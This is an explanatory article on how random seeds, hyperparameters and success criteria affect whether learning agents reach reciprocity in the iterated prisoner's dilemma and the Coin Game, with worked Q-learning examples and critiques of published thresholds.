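# How random seeds and hyperparameters decide whether learning agents reciprocate in social dilemmas

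## Reciprocity, learning agents and what changes from run to run

The iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD) is a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Game theorists use it to study how self-interested parties come to cooperate, and machine-learning researchers use it to test learning agents, which are programs that begin with more or less arbitrary behaviour and adjust it as they play to collect more reward. Two such agents sometimes settle into reciprocity, in which each cooperates when the other cooperates and defects when the other defects, but often they defect forever. The same program can produce either outcome if one setting, or only the random numbers, are changed.

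The usual payoffs for one round are these, with the row player's points first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player more whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the other defects). But if both defect, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would get if both cooperated. Games with this conflict between individual and joint interest are called social dilemmas. The four payoffs are usually written as T for the temptation to defect (5), R for the reward of mutual cooperation (3), P for the punishment of mutual defection (1) and S for the sucker's payoff (0).

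In a repeated game, the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A point earned k rounds from now is worth γ^k today, so three points in every round forever add up to 3/(1 − γ), which is 7.5 at γ = 0.6 and 75 at γ = 0.96.

### Strategies that remember one round

Most experiments with small agents use memory-one policies, which depend only on what both players did in the previous round. Five probabilities of cooperating then describe a player completely: one for the opening move and one for each of the four things that can have just happened. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, trained their IPD agents in this form. Some well-known strategies look like this:

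| Strategy | Opening move | Both cooperated | Only the other defected | Only this player defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Some papers print only the last four columns, as letters. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), for instance, prints tit-for-tat as (C, D, C, D). A learning agent's table usually holds fractions, which training raises or lowers.

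Tit-for-tat (TFT) cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. It became famous through two tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who invited people to submit strategies and paired each with all the others. As he recounts in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, TFT was the simplest entry in the first tournament and won. It won again in the second, which was larger and whose entrants all knew the result of the first.

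### Why the repeated game has several equilibria

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone. The single-round game has exactly one, in which both defect. Two players who always defect are in equilibrium however long the game lasts, because a player who cooperates alone gets 0 instead of 1. Two TFT players are also in equilibrium if both value future payoffs enough, because a player who defects loses more in later rounds than they gain immediately.

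There are many other equilibria. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies the folk theorem to the payoffs above. If the players are patient enough, any pair of average payoffs that the game can produce and that gives each player more than 1 is the result of some equilibrium. This includes (3, 3), but also lopsided deals such as 4.3 for one player and 1.01 for the other. Knowing that two agents "converged to an equilibrium" therefore rules out almost nothing, so it matters which equilibrium the learning rule led to.

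### When cooperating with a tit-for-tat player pays

Suppose the opponent always plays TFT. It copies the learner's last move, so the learner only ever faces an opponent about to cooperate or one about to defect. A best reply needs one move for each case, which leaves three patterns of play to compare.

- Cooperating always earns 3/(1 − γ).
- Defecting always earns 5 once and then 1 forever, which is 5 + γ/(1 − γ).
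- Alternating, with a defection first, earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which is 5/(1 − γ²).

Cooperation does at least as well as permanent defection when 3 ≥ 5(1 − γ) + γ, which means γ ≥ 1/2. It does at least as well as alternation when 3(1 + γ) ≥ 5, which means γ ≥ 2/3. One lapse gains 2 points now (5 instead of 3) and loses 3 points in the next round (0 instead of 3), so a player should resist it only if 3γ ≥ 2, which gives the second threshold. In terms of the payoffs, the two thresholds are (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S).

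| γ | Always cooperate | Always defect | Alternate | Best reply to TFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.00 | 5.67 | 5.95 | Alternate |
| 0.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.67 | Alternate |
| 0.6 | 7.50 | 6.50 | 7.81 | Alternate |
| 0.8 | 15.00 | 9.00 | 13.89 | Cooperate |
| 0.96 | 75.00 | 29.00 | 63.78 | Cooperate |

Grim trigger needs only γ ≥ 1/2, because it never cooperates again after a defection, so a defector cannot exploit it repeatedly by alternating between defection and cooperation. When γ is between 1/2 and 2/3, two grim trigger players can therefore sustain cooperation, but two TFT players cannot.

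Garrido-Merchán argues that the discount factor γ is one line in a configuration file, and that a researcher who finds defection at γ = 0.4 and cooperation at γ = 0.6 has measured the threshold of 1/2, not a property of the learning algorithm. This is right, but a discount factor above the threshold only makes cooperation possible. Foerster and colleagues set γ to 0.96, and their ordinary learners still ended up defecting almost every time.

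The thresholds also depend on the payoffs. Foerster and colleagues used −1 for mutual cooperation, −2 for mutual defection, 0 for the lone defector and −3 for the lone cooperator, which put both thresholds at 1/2. In the game used in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026), the competing replies to TFT have equal value at γ = 0.2. The same discount factor may therefore have a quite different effect in another paper's game.

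### The Coin Game

Agents in the IPD choose between two actions labelled cooperate and defect, but in the Coin Game, which Lerer and Peysakhovich proposed as a harder relative, they have to learn what counts as cooperating. A red agent and a blue agent move around a small grid with one coin, red or blue, at a random spot. Whoever reaches the coin gets 1 point, and if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. A new coin then appears.

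When both agents take every coin they can, the taker gains 1 point per coin and the other agent loses 2 points half the time, so their expected combined score is zero. When each takes only its own colour, each coin adds 1 point and neither agent loses any. Cooperating means leaving the other agent's coins alone over many moves, and Foerster and colleagues gave their agents recurrent neural networks (networks with an internal memory) to learn this. Agents that pick up coins indiscriminately take their own colour about half the time, so 50% is the baseline for any reported share of own-colour coins.

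### Two ways to treat the other learner

An independent learner, or naive learner, learns to increase its own reward and treats the other agent as a fixed part of the environment. OpenAI's *Learning to model other minds* (2017) compares this to treating the other agent like a tree. The assumption fails when both agents are training, because each is adapting to a partner that will have changed by the next update.

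Opponent shaping is learning that takes into account how the agent's own behaviour changes what the other agent learns. If a partner will learn to cooperate when its defection meets retaliation, then retaliating has a value that an independent learner does not account for. The best-known method is Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), introduced by Foerster and colleagues in 2017. A LOLA agent optimises the reward it would get after the opponent's next learning step.

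### What a seed changes and what a hyperparameter changes

A run is one complete training of a set of agents. Computers produce random numbers from a starting number, the seed, so the seed fixes all the chance events of a run. In a social-dilemma experiment these are typically:

- the initialization, meaning the policy, weights or value estimates with which each agent begins;
- exploration, the occasional random moves that agents make to find out what happens;
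- the moves sampled from each agent's probabilities, and in the Coin Game the colours and positions of the coins;
- the order of updates, where agents or batches of experience take turns.

A hyperparameter is a setting that the researcher chooses before training, such as the learning rate (the size of each adjustment), the discount factor, the exploration rate or the number of episodes per update. Foerster and colleagues, for example, used a learning rate of 0.005 for the part of the agent that picks moves, with 4,000 episodes per batch. The researcher also chooses in advance the policy parameterization, which is how numbers are turned into a policy, for example through a table of five probabilities or a neural network.

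Seeds and hyperparameters need separate treatment because they support different claims. Nobody has a reason to prefer seed 7 to seed 8, so a researcher can average over seeds and attribute the spread to chance. But researchers choose the learning rate, and a result obtained at 0.005 can't be assumed to hold at other values until someone tests them. Initialization involves both, since the researcher chooses the distribution of starting weights and the seed determines which weights are drawn from it.

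Garrido-Merchán lists a "shared random seed", along with memory and the discount factor, among the things that determine which outcomes agents can sustain. The phrase refers to a random signal that both players can see during play, such as a public coin toss, and use to coordinate. It is unrelated to the seed number that starts a run.

Hyperparameters can change the outcome directly. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) maps two-player outcomes by learning rate and discount factor, and shows regions of high cooperation, low cooperation and full defection. Hyperparameters can also control how much the seed matters. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) describes a population of agents that all start with the same policy. At a low learning rate, chance events average out and every agent follows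 the average path. At a higher learning rate, with nothing else changed, random sampling makes the agents' policies diverge until a cooperating cluster can form.

The number of agents also affects how much results vary from run to run. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, simulated populations in which learning is deterministic once each agent has its starting strategy and learning rate. With 10 agents, repeated runs under the same settings often differed in whether cooperation won. With 1,000, they nearly always had the same outcome, because large random draws of strategies and learning rates are much alike. An experiment with two agents is at the noisy end of this scale.

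### Basins of attraction

Learning changes the agents in small steps, so where they finish depends on where they start. An outcome's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which learning leads to it.

Wolfe and Plotkin's model gives a simple picture of how two learners' starting point can decide whether they reciprocate. Cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b. The partner's degree of reciprocity, r, is how much likelier the partner is to cooperate after a cooperation than after a defection. One extra unit of cooperation costs c and brings back b × r, so a player gains by cooperating more only if r exceeds c/b. Two identical learners that almost never cooperate after a defection can be placed on a line from r = 0, always defect, to r = 1, tit-for-tat. Suppose c/b = 1/2. If the learners start below 1/2, each gains by cooperating less, which lowers r and gives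 the other even less reason to cooperate, so both move to 0. If they start above 1/2, the same feedback moves them towards 1. The picture is idealised above 1/2, because real learners there would begin to forgive defections and leave the line.

This is why the initial amount of cooperation is a poor guide to the outcome. Two players who always cooperate look identical to two who play TFT in every round. Yet *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations* (2021) reports that selfish learning leads the unconditional cooperators to mutual defection, while the TFT players keep cooperating. Unconditional cooperators have r = 0, so each learns that defecting goes unpunished.

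With the payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0, the required r depends on how often the players already cooperate. Fujimoto and Kaneko (2019), in *Emergence of Exploitation as Symmetry Breaking in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, derived the learning equations for two players who respond to each other's last move. By their formula, the required r is 1/4 when both players nearly always defect and 2/3 when both nearly always cooperate. They also found a third outcome, in which one player permanently exploits the other but the exploited player still does better than under mutual defection.

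The outcome depends in an intricate way on the players' starting strategies. In one set of trials, with the reward for mutual cooperation raised slightly to 3.25, player 1 always started close to TFT, cooperating with probability 0.9 after a cooperation and 0.1 after a defection. Player 2 also started at 0.9 after a cooperation, but its starting probability of cooperating after a defection varied. When that probability was 0.1, the pair ended in full cooperation. At 0.25 player 1 ended up exploiting player 2, at 0.65 they cooperated again, and at 0.7 player 2 exploited player 1. Fujimoto and Kaneko's equations contain no randomness, so these differences came entirely from the starting values, which the seed sets in an ordinary experiment.

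The discount factor γ changes which starting conditions favor defection. In a model where better-earning strategies spread through a population, *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (2026) identifies a critical discount factor below which every mixed starting population ends in defection. Economists have a related measure based on beliefs, which *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (2021) defines. Suppose a player thinks the other will use grim trigger with probability p and will otherwise always defect. The basin of always-defect is the range of p, from 0 up to some p*, in which defecting earns more. The equation for p* in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022), applied to the payoffs here, gives p* = (1 − γ)/(3γ − 1). The basin covers the whole range of p at γ = 0.5, half of it at 0.6, about 14% at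 0.8 and about 2% at 0.96.

On that measure, cooperation at 0.96 should be easy, but for independent learners it clearly isn't. A freshly initialised agent behaves more like a random player than a grim-trigger player, so the trust in the other player that p* measures has little effect.

### How often, and under which settings?

When researchers report that their agents learn to reciprocate, a reader needs to know how often the agents do so and under which settings. The LOLA results show that even the frequency can be hard to judge. Over 50 runs in the IPD with exact updates, Foerster and colleagues give the probability of playing TFT as 81.0% for LOLA agents and 20.8% for naive learners. The naive learners' average reward was −1.98 a round with a standard deviation of 0.14, which is exactly what one cooperating run at −1 and 49 defecting runs at −2 would produce. If 20.8% were the share of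 runs that ended in cooperation, about ten runs would have cooperated and the average would have been about −1.8.

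## Deciding whether a trained pair has learned reciprocity

A researcher who trains 20 pairs of agents has to decide which pairs count as reciprocal before reporting results. Trained policies are rarely clear-cut, and an agent may cooperate with probability 0.97 after one kind of round and 0.45 after another. A researcher who picks the cut-off after seeing these numbers can usually find one that makes the method look good.

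Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, wrote down all but one of their pass rules before checking their own copies of older opponent-shaping methods. For SHAPER, a method that can earn more than the mutual-cooperation reward of 3 by exploiting its partner, they set the pass mark at 3.15. They recorded a failure because the three runs averaged 2.97 and only one passed. With a pass mark of 2.9, the same average would have passed.

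Counting a run as a success when both agents earn about 3 a round does not test for reciprocity, because two agents that always cooperate play exactly like two tit-for-tat (TFT) players. No statistic computed from a pair's own play can separate them. They differ only in how they would respond to a defection, so the researcher has to determine that response from the policy or defect against the agent and observe what it does.

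### The "finds TFT" criterion

Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced POLA, a modification of LOLA, and compared the two methods by how many of 20 runs "find TFT". A run does so if it meets two conditions:

- the agents' average reward is above 80% of the social optimum, which is what they would earn if both always cooperated;
- both agents cooperate with probability below 0.65 if the other agent defected in the previous round.

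Zhao and colleagues call these thresholds "somewhat arbitrary". They also report the average probability of cooperation after each possible outcome of the previous round, so readers can check the conclusions without the thresholds.

In their game, an agent gives up 1 unit of reward to cooperate, and each cooperation gives each agent f/2. The game is a prisoner's dilemma for any f between 1 and 2. At f = 4/3, each agent gets 1/3 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2/3 and a lone cooperator gets −1/3. This is the LOLA paper's game on a different scale. Each cooperation adds f − 1 to the pair's combined reward whatever the other agent does, so the 80% bar means that more than 80% of the agents' moves are cooperative.

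Four of the policies below appeared in the previous section. The fifth, win-stay lose-shift, repeats its last move after a good payoff and changes it after a bad one. It counts payoffs of 5 and 3 as good and 1 and 0 as bad, so it cooperates after mutual cooperation or mutual defection and defects otherwise. It opens with cooperation. Each policy plays a copy of itself.

| Policy | Cooperative moves | Probability of cooperating after only the other defected | Probability of cooperating after both defected | Finds TFT? |
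|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 100% | 1 | 1 | No |
| Always defect | 0% | 0 | 0 | No |
| Tit-for-tat | 100% | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Grim trigger | 100% | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 100% | 0 | 1 | No |

Win-stay lose-shift is an awkward case for this test. Two agents playing it sustain full cooperation and recover from accidents. After one mistaken defection, both defect for a round and then both cooperate again. The strategy still fails the test because it cooperates after a round in which both agents defected. Averaging this case with the one where only the other agent defected would give a score of 0.5, which passes, so anyone borrowing the test should state that the bar applies to each case.

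Whether win-stay lose-shift should fail the test depends on the game. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who defects once against it gets 5 and then 1, instead of 3 in both rounds. The totals are equal, so any discounting favors defection. At f = 1.6, which Zhao and colleagues also ran, the same defection gains 0.2 and loses 0.6 a round later. That deters any player with a discount factor above 1/3, but win-stay lose-shift still fails the test.

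Grim trigger passes the criterion although it never forgives, because it differs from TFT only in what it does after being the lone defector, and the criterion has no condition on that. This gap matters for at least one disagreement in the literature. *Inducing Cooperative behaviour in Sequential-Social dilemmas through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Badjatiya, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020) trains agents with a "status-quo loss", an extra training term that makes an agent weigh what would happen if the current situation repeated for several steps, and reports that they evolve cooperative behaviour. Zhao and colleagues object that a 2021 version of the method learns to defect after either one-sided outcome and therefore has not learned reciprocity. But grim trigger does the same, and it passes their numerical rule.

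The second condition must hold for both agents, not just on average. If one agent plays TFT and its partner always cooperates, they earn perfect rewards and their average probability of cooperating after a defection is 0.5, so the pair would pass if judged on the average. It should fail, and it does when each agent is judged separately.

### Moving the thresholds

The 80% threshold has to be recalculated for each payoff table. Mutual defection gives 0 in Zhao and colleagues' game, so their threshold is 80% of the way from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the equivalent threshold is 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.6. Taking 80% of 3 instead gives 2.4, which two agents can exceed by taking turns exploiting each other, since 5 and 0 average to 2.5. With the LOLA paper's payoffs, the equivalent threshold is −1.2, while 80% of −1 is −0.8, which no pair can reach.

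Even on the right scale, small changes to the thresholds can greatly change how many runs count as reciprocal. Suppose both agents cooperate with probability p after the other cooperates and q after the other defects. Their long-run cooperation rate x satisfies x = px + q(1 − x), so x = q/(1 − p + q). Here are five invented runs, all with p = 0.97, scored under four pairs of thresholds (minimum cooperation rate, maximum q).

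| Run | q | Cooperation rate | 80%, 0.65 | 75%, 0.65 | 80%, 0.50 | 75%, 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 62.5% | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| B | 0.10 | 76.9% | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| C | 0.30 | 90.9% | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| D | 0.60 | 95.2% | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| E | 0.70 | 95.9% | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| **Successes** | | | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

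The same five runs therefore have a success rate of anywhere from 20% to 80%, depending on the criterion. Run A is the closest to TFT but fails every criterion, because its agents occasionally defect by accident and then echo each other's defections for a long time. The averaging method also matters. If the researcher scores discounted cooperation at γ = 0.96, starting from a cooperative opening, run B's score rises to 82.5% and passes the original criterion.

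Reporting average probabilities is of limited help, because an average doesn't show how many agents meet a given threshold. With neural-network policies at f = 4/3, POLA agents cooperated with an average probability of 0.45 after a round in which only the other agent had defected. If all 40 agents (two in each of 20 runs) were at 0.45, all of them would fall below a threshold of 0.65 and none below a threshold of 0.4. If 18 were at 1 and 22 at 0, the average would be the same, but 22 agents would fall below either threshold.

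Wolfe and Plotkin's condition for cooperation to pay, that the partner's reciprocity r exceeds c/b, gives a less arbitrary threshold for the second condition. In Zhao and colleagues' game, the cost is 1 − f/2 and the benefit is f/2. An agent that always cooperates after cooperation has r = 1 − q, so, ignoring discounting, q must be below 2 − 2/f, which is 0.18 at f = 1.1, 0.5 at f = 4/3 and 0.75 at f = 1.6. At f = 4/3, an agent with q = 0.64 satisfies the second condition, but a partner earns about 0.43 a round by always defecting against it and only 0.33 by cooperating, so a learning partner would have reason to exploit it.

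### Testing against scripted opponents

Reading probabilities off a table works only for memory-one policies. Zhao and colleagues trained recurrent networks that respond to the whole history of play, then tested them against a scripted opponent that always defects. The best possible reward against this opponent in their game is 0, and an agent that stops cooperating gets close to that.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the long-run average against an always-defector is 1 for TFT, grim trigger and always defect, 0.5 for win-stay lose-shift (which cooperates every other round) and 0 for always cooperate. Since always defect earns the maximum, this test can identify reciprocity only when combined with the reward the agents earn with each other. *LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque et al., 2024) based its success thresholds on both measurements. An always-defect agent passes only the test against the defector,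 an always-cooperate agent passes only the test against a copy of itself, and a TFT-like agent passes both.

A script that tests whether an agent forgives should defect for a few rounds and then cooperate, because an always-defector can't test this. TFT returns to cooperation one round after the script does, and grim trigger never does. Win-stay lose-shift returns to cooperation if the script defected an even number of times, but after an odd number it keeps exploiting the script forever.

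Testing how the agent treats a partner it could exploit is also useful. Lee and colleagues' agents, which keep learning during play, cooperated with copies of themselves in 99.8% of the final rounds. Against a naive learner, they cooperated in 16.4% of rounds by the end, while the learner cooperated in 92.9%. These agents reciprocate with their copies but exploit the naive learner, which a test using only self-play and an always-defector could easily miss.

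The researcher should also decide in advance when to run these tests during training. Aghajohari and colleagues observed that their IPD agents eventually did nothing but cooperate, and then became less likely to retaliate against a defection. A run can therefore pass at one checkpoint and fail at a later one even though its self-play reward is the same.

### The Coin Game proxy

In the Coin Game, researchers usually measure cooperation as the share of collected coins that match the collector's colour. If this share is s and the pair collects k coins per step, the game's scoring gives them a combined reward of k(2s − 1) per step.

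The share s does not measure k. Aghajohari and colleagues point out that agents must learn to take coins before they can learn whether to cooperate. Agents that wander at random and skilled agents that grab every coin in reach both sit at the 50% baseline, while a pair that collects one coin in a whole episode, by luck the right colour, scores 100%. The combined reward is not enough either, because it is zero both for skilled defectors (s = 0.5) and for agents that never find a coin (k = 0). A researcher therefore needs both k and s, and also needs to test the agents against the always-defector, because agents that leave each other's coins alone unconditionally have a perfect share. Zhao and colleagues plotted the share, the average reward, and the reward agents earned against a script that always heads for the nearest coin.

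Aghajohari and colleagues used reward thresholds at three levels, and their "strong" level is looser than its name suggests. It requires a return of at least 0.2 when the two agents play each other and at least −0.2 against an always-defector, after multiplying returns by the longest possible distance to a coin. That distance is 2 on a 3×3 grid, so the agents need only 0.1 a step with each other, whereas two agents that always cooperate get 0.35. By the formula above, a pair collecting coins as fast as those cooperators would meet this threshold with s at about 64%.

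They also chose the strong level in light of the results. Their own method, LOQA, earned much more than its rivals on large grids, so they set that level at a high performance. They designed the weak and medium levels so that every method would pass. This is a reasonable way to display a difference that the returns already show, but the pass counts at the strong level aren't independent evidence for it.

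### Controls for a success bar

Agents trained without the method should fail whatever criterion is used. The natural control is ordinary independent learners with the same game, network and starting policies, scored by the same code. In Zhao and colleagues' memory-one experiment, naive learners never found TFT. As a second control, they set f below 1, where cooperating no longer benefits even the pair. Every algorithm defected, so the criterion doesn't record successes when there is nothing to gain from cooperating.

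The control and the tested method need matching starting policies because, as Zhao and colleagues note, naive learners can find TFT by themselves if they begin close enough to it. A control that starts from random policies is therefore no use for a method that starts near TFT. A threshold that looks sensible can also fail to separate reciprocating pairs from controls. Lee and colleagues called one Coin Game check uninformative after a control pair passed it.

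A scripted TFT pair is also a useful control for false negatives. If the pair fails with the same small amount of move noise as the trained agents, as run A did above, the bar is rejecting the behaviour it was meant to find.

### Yes/no criteria and continuous measures

Instead of setting a bar, one can report numbers on a scale. Two common choices are the cooperation rate, the share of cooperative moves when the agents play each other, and the cooperation gap, the probability of cooperating after the other agent cooperated minus the probability after it defected. The values for the five policies, with each possible previous round weighted equally, are as follows.

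| Policy | Cooperation rate | After C | After D | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The gap distinguishes TFT from grim trigger, which the yes/no criterion can't do. But win-stay lose-shift and always cooperate get the same two numbers, although only win-stay lose-shift retaliates. The gap weights all situations equally. They could instead be weighted by how often they occur, but the gap would then be undefined for a pair that always cooperates, because such a pair produces no defections to average over.

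A yes/no criterion doesn't record how far a run is from the threshold. Runs D and E above differ by 0.1 in q but fall on opposite sides of the 0.65 threshold, while A and E both count as failures although A's agents nearly always retaliate and E's usually forgive. Continuous measures keep those differences, but averaging them over runs hides how many runs learned each behavior. Twenty grim-trigger pairs have an average cooperation rate of 1 and an average gap of 0.5, and a mix of ten TFT pairs and ten pairs that always cooperate has the same averages. With memory-one agents, there is little reason to choose between the two kinds of measure, because the five probabilities for each agent in each run fit in a small file. If that file is published, readers who doubt the threshold can apply another.

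## What tips independent learners towards cooperation or defection

Sandholm and Crites (1996) trained independent learners on the IPD, using Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of what each move is worth, and some very small neural networks. *Oases of Cooperation* (Barnett and Burden, 2022) reports that reliable cooperation was hard to get, particularly with the networks. Many later results are similar. For example, Foerster and colleagues' naive learners nearly always defected. But independent learners do sometimes settle on cooperation. For Q-learners, this depends on their initial value estimates, how often they explore, how fast they update and how long they train.

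### The Q-learning update

A Q-learner with one round of memory keeps eight numbers, one for each combination of what just happened (four possibilities) and what it does next (two). The number Q(s, a) estimates the total discounted reward that follows from making move a in situation s. After each round the agent changes one of them:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and max Q(s′, ·) is the larger of the two values in s′. The bracketed term is the gap between the value estimated from this round and the old estimate. The step size α, also called the learning rate, sets how much of that gap the agent closes.

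The agent normally makes the move with the higher value, but with a small probability ε, the exploration rate, it explores. Papers define exploration differently. In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2025), the agent makes the lower-valued move with probability ε. In the simulations in *Q-learning with biased policy rules* (Compte, 2023), it picks one of the two moves at random with probability ε, so it makes the lower-valued one with probability ε/2. An ε of 0.1 in Compte's paper therefore corresponds to 0.05 in Bertrand and colleagues'.

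### Seven rounds by hand

Bertrand and colleagues' experiments use a mild prisoner's dilemma. Each agent gets 3.6 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3.8 and the cooperator gets 1.8. With a discount factor of 0.6, each agent's total discounted payoff is 2/0.4 = 5 if both always defect and 3.6/0.4 = 9 if both always cooperate.

Suppose two learners start with identical tables, have both just defected, and never explore. The starting values below are invented for the example.

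| What just happened | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Both defected | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| Both cooperated | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| Only one defected | 4.9 | 5.0 |

Defecting has the higher value in every row, so both agents begin as always-defectors. With α = 0.5, each update moves a value halfway to its new estimate. In round 1 both defect, and the new estimate is 2 + 0.6 × 6 = 5.6, so the value of defecting after mutual defection drops from 6 to 5.8.

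| Round | What just happened | Both agents | Value that changes | Old | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both defected | Defect | Defecting after mutual defection | 6.00 | 5.80 |
| 2 | Both defected | Defect | Defecting after mutual defection | 5.80 | 5.64 |
| 3 | Both defected | Defect | Defecting after mutual defection | 5.64 | 5.51 |
| 4 | Both defected | Cooperate | Cooperating after mutual defection | 5.60 | 6.85 |
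| 5 | Both cooperated | Defect | Defecting after mutual cooperation | 7.50 | 6.81 |
| 6 | Both defected | Cooperate | Cooperating after mutual defection | 6.85 | 7.33 |
| 7 | Both cooperated | Cooperate | Cooperating after mutual cooperation | 7.00 | 7.40 |

By round 3 the value of defecting has fallen below 5.6, the value of cooperating, which has not been updated, so both agents switch to cooperating. They defect once more in round 5, which lowers the value of defecting after mutual cooperation below 7. From round 6 on they cooperate every time, having learned win-stay lose-shift.

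If only the starting value of cooperating after mutual defection changes, from 5.6 to 4.9, the agents defect forever. The value of defecting still falls towards 5, but it never gets as low as 4.9.

Exploration can move this second pair to cooperation, but only if both agents explore in the same round. Suppose their value for defecting has settled at 5. If one agent cooperates alone, it gets 1.8, and its value for cooperating falls from 4.9 to 4.85. Its partner gets 3.8, and the partner's value for defecting rises from 5 to 5.9. Both agents are now further from cooperating. If both cooperate in the same round, each gets 3.6 and reaches a situation whose best value is 7.5, so the value of cooperating rises to 6.5. Two rounds later they have settled into cooperation, which lasts unless further exploration disturbs it.

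Under Bertrand and colleagues' definition of exploration, with ε = 0.1, exactly one agent explores in 18% of rounds and both explore in 1%. With ε = 0.01, one agent explores in about 2% of rounds and both in 0.01%. The seed determines when the rare rounds of joint exploration occur, and a run may end before one does.

### When Q-learners provably cooperate

Bertrand and colleagues proved that the route in the first example is general in self-play, where one Q-table drives both players. A policy can last only if it is the best choice according to the values it produces. Only three memory-one policies can meet this condition: always defect, grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift.

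Tit-for-tat (TFT) is not on the list because, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, no discount factor γ meets both of its requirements. As calculated earlier, cooperating with a TFT player is worthwhile only if γ is at least 2/3. TFT also requires players to keep defecting after mutual defection. A player who instead cooperates once and then returns to TFT starts an alternation worth 5γ/(1 − γ²), compared with 1/(1 − γ) for continued defection. Continued defection is at least as good only if γ is at most 1/4.

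The payoffs limit which cooperative policies a Q-learner can keep in self-play. Win-stay lose-shift lasts only if the discount factor γ exceeds (T − R)/(R − P) and exploration is rare enough. That threshold is 0.125 in Bertrand and colleagues' game. With the usual payoffs it is 1, which no discount factor can exceed, so grim trigger is the only cooperative policy left.

Without exploration, the theorem guarantees win-stay lose-shift if the agents begin as always-defectors who have just defected and their starting values meet these conditions (numbers for the game above):

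- The value of cooperating after mutual defection lies above 5, which is what permanent mutual defection is worth, and below 6.5.
- The value of cooperating after mutual cooperation lies above 6.5 and below 9, which is what permanent cooperation is worth.
- The value of defecting after mutual defection lies below the value of cooperating after mutual cooperation.

Alternating between joint defection and joint cooperation, starting with a defection, is worth 6.5. Reinforcement-learning researchers call high starting values like these optimistic. In Bertrand and colleagues' illustrations, agents whose starting values broke one of the conditions did not reach win-stay lose-shift.

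The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A neural network's starting values come from random weights, so suitable ones can't simply be set directly. Bertrand and colleagues suggest first training with ε = 1/2, which makes both players move at random. In their game this gives a value of 7.25 for defecting and 7.05 for cooperating in every situation, and 7.05 exceeds the 6.5 limit. Yet starting from those values, with α = 0.1 and no exploration, the update leads to win-stay lose-shift after nine rounds.

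With exploration, the agents reach a cooperative policy with probability at least 1 − δ if the exploration rate ε is small enough and the step size α is at most C log(1/ε)/log(1/δ), where C is a constant. Cutting ε from 0.1 to 0.01 doubles the largest step size the theorem allows. Bertrand and colleagues give no value for C, so researchers can tell from the theorem which way to adjust the settings but not how far. They also count "lose-shift" as a cooperative policy. Two lose-shift agents alternate between joint cooperation and joint defection, so they average 2.8 a round, halfway between the payoffs for permanent defection and permanent cooperation.

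The theorem assumes that both agents share one table, which is its biggest difference from most experiments. Separate tables diverge as soon as one agent explores alone, as in the example above. Bertrand and colleagues call self-play the major limitation of their analysis. They point to simulations by Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) in which separate learners kept moving between strategies but mostly played win-stay lose-shift. Bertrand and colleagues also trained a neural-network version in self-play, after a warm-up against a random opponent. On average, the five runs they plotted moved from always defect to win-stay lose-shift.

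### Success rates across step size and exploration

Bertrand and colleagues also measured how often cooperation emerges. For each pair of α and ε, they ran the game 100 times for 2,000 rounds, with optimistic starting values. At ε = 0.2, cooperation did not emerge in any run, because win-stay lose-shift is no longer stable with that much exploration. Smaller values of α and ε gave more cooperation.

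When the run length is fixed, lowering α helps only up to a point, because the learning time grows as 1/α. In the hand example, the first switch to cooperation takes 3 rounds at α = 0.5, 13 rounds at 0.1 and about 1,300 at 0.001. At α = 0.001, a 2,000-round run has only about 700 rounds left after that switch, so a researcher who lowers α also has to lengthen the runs.

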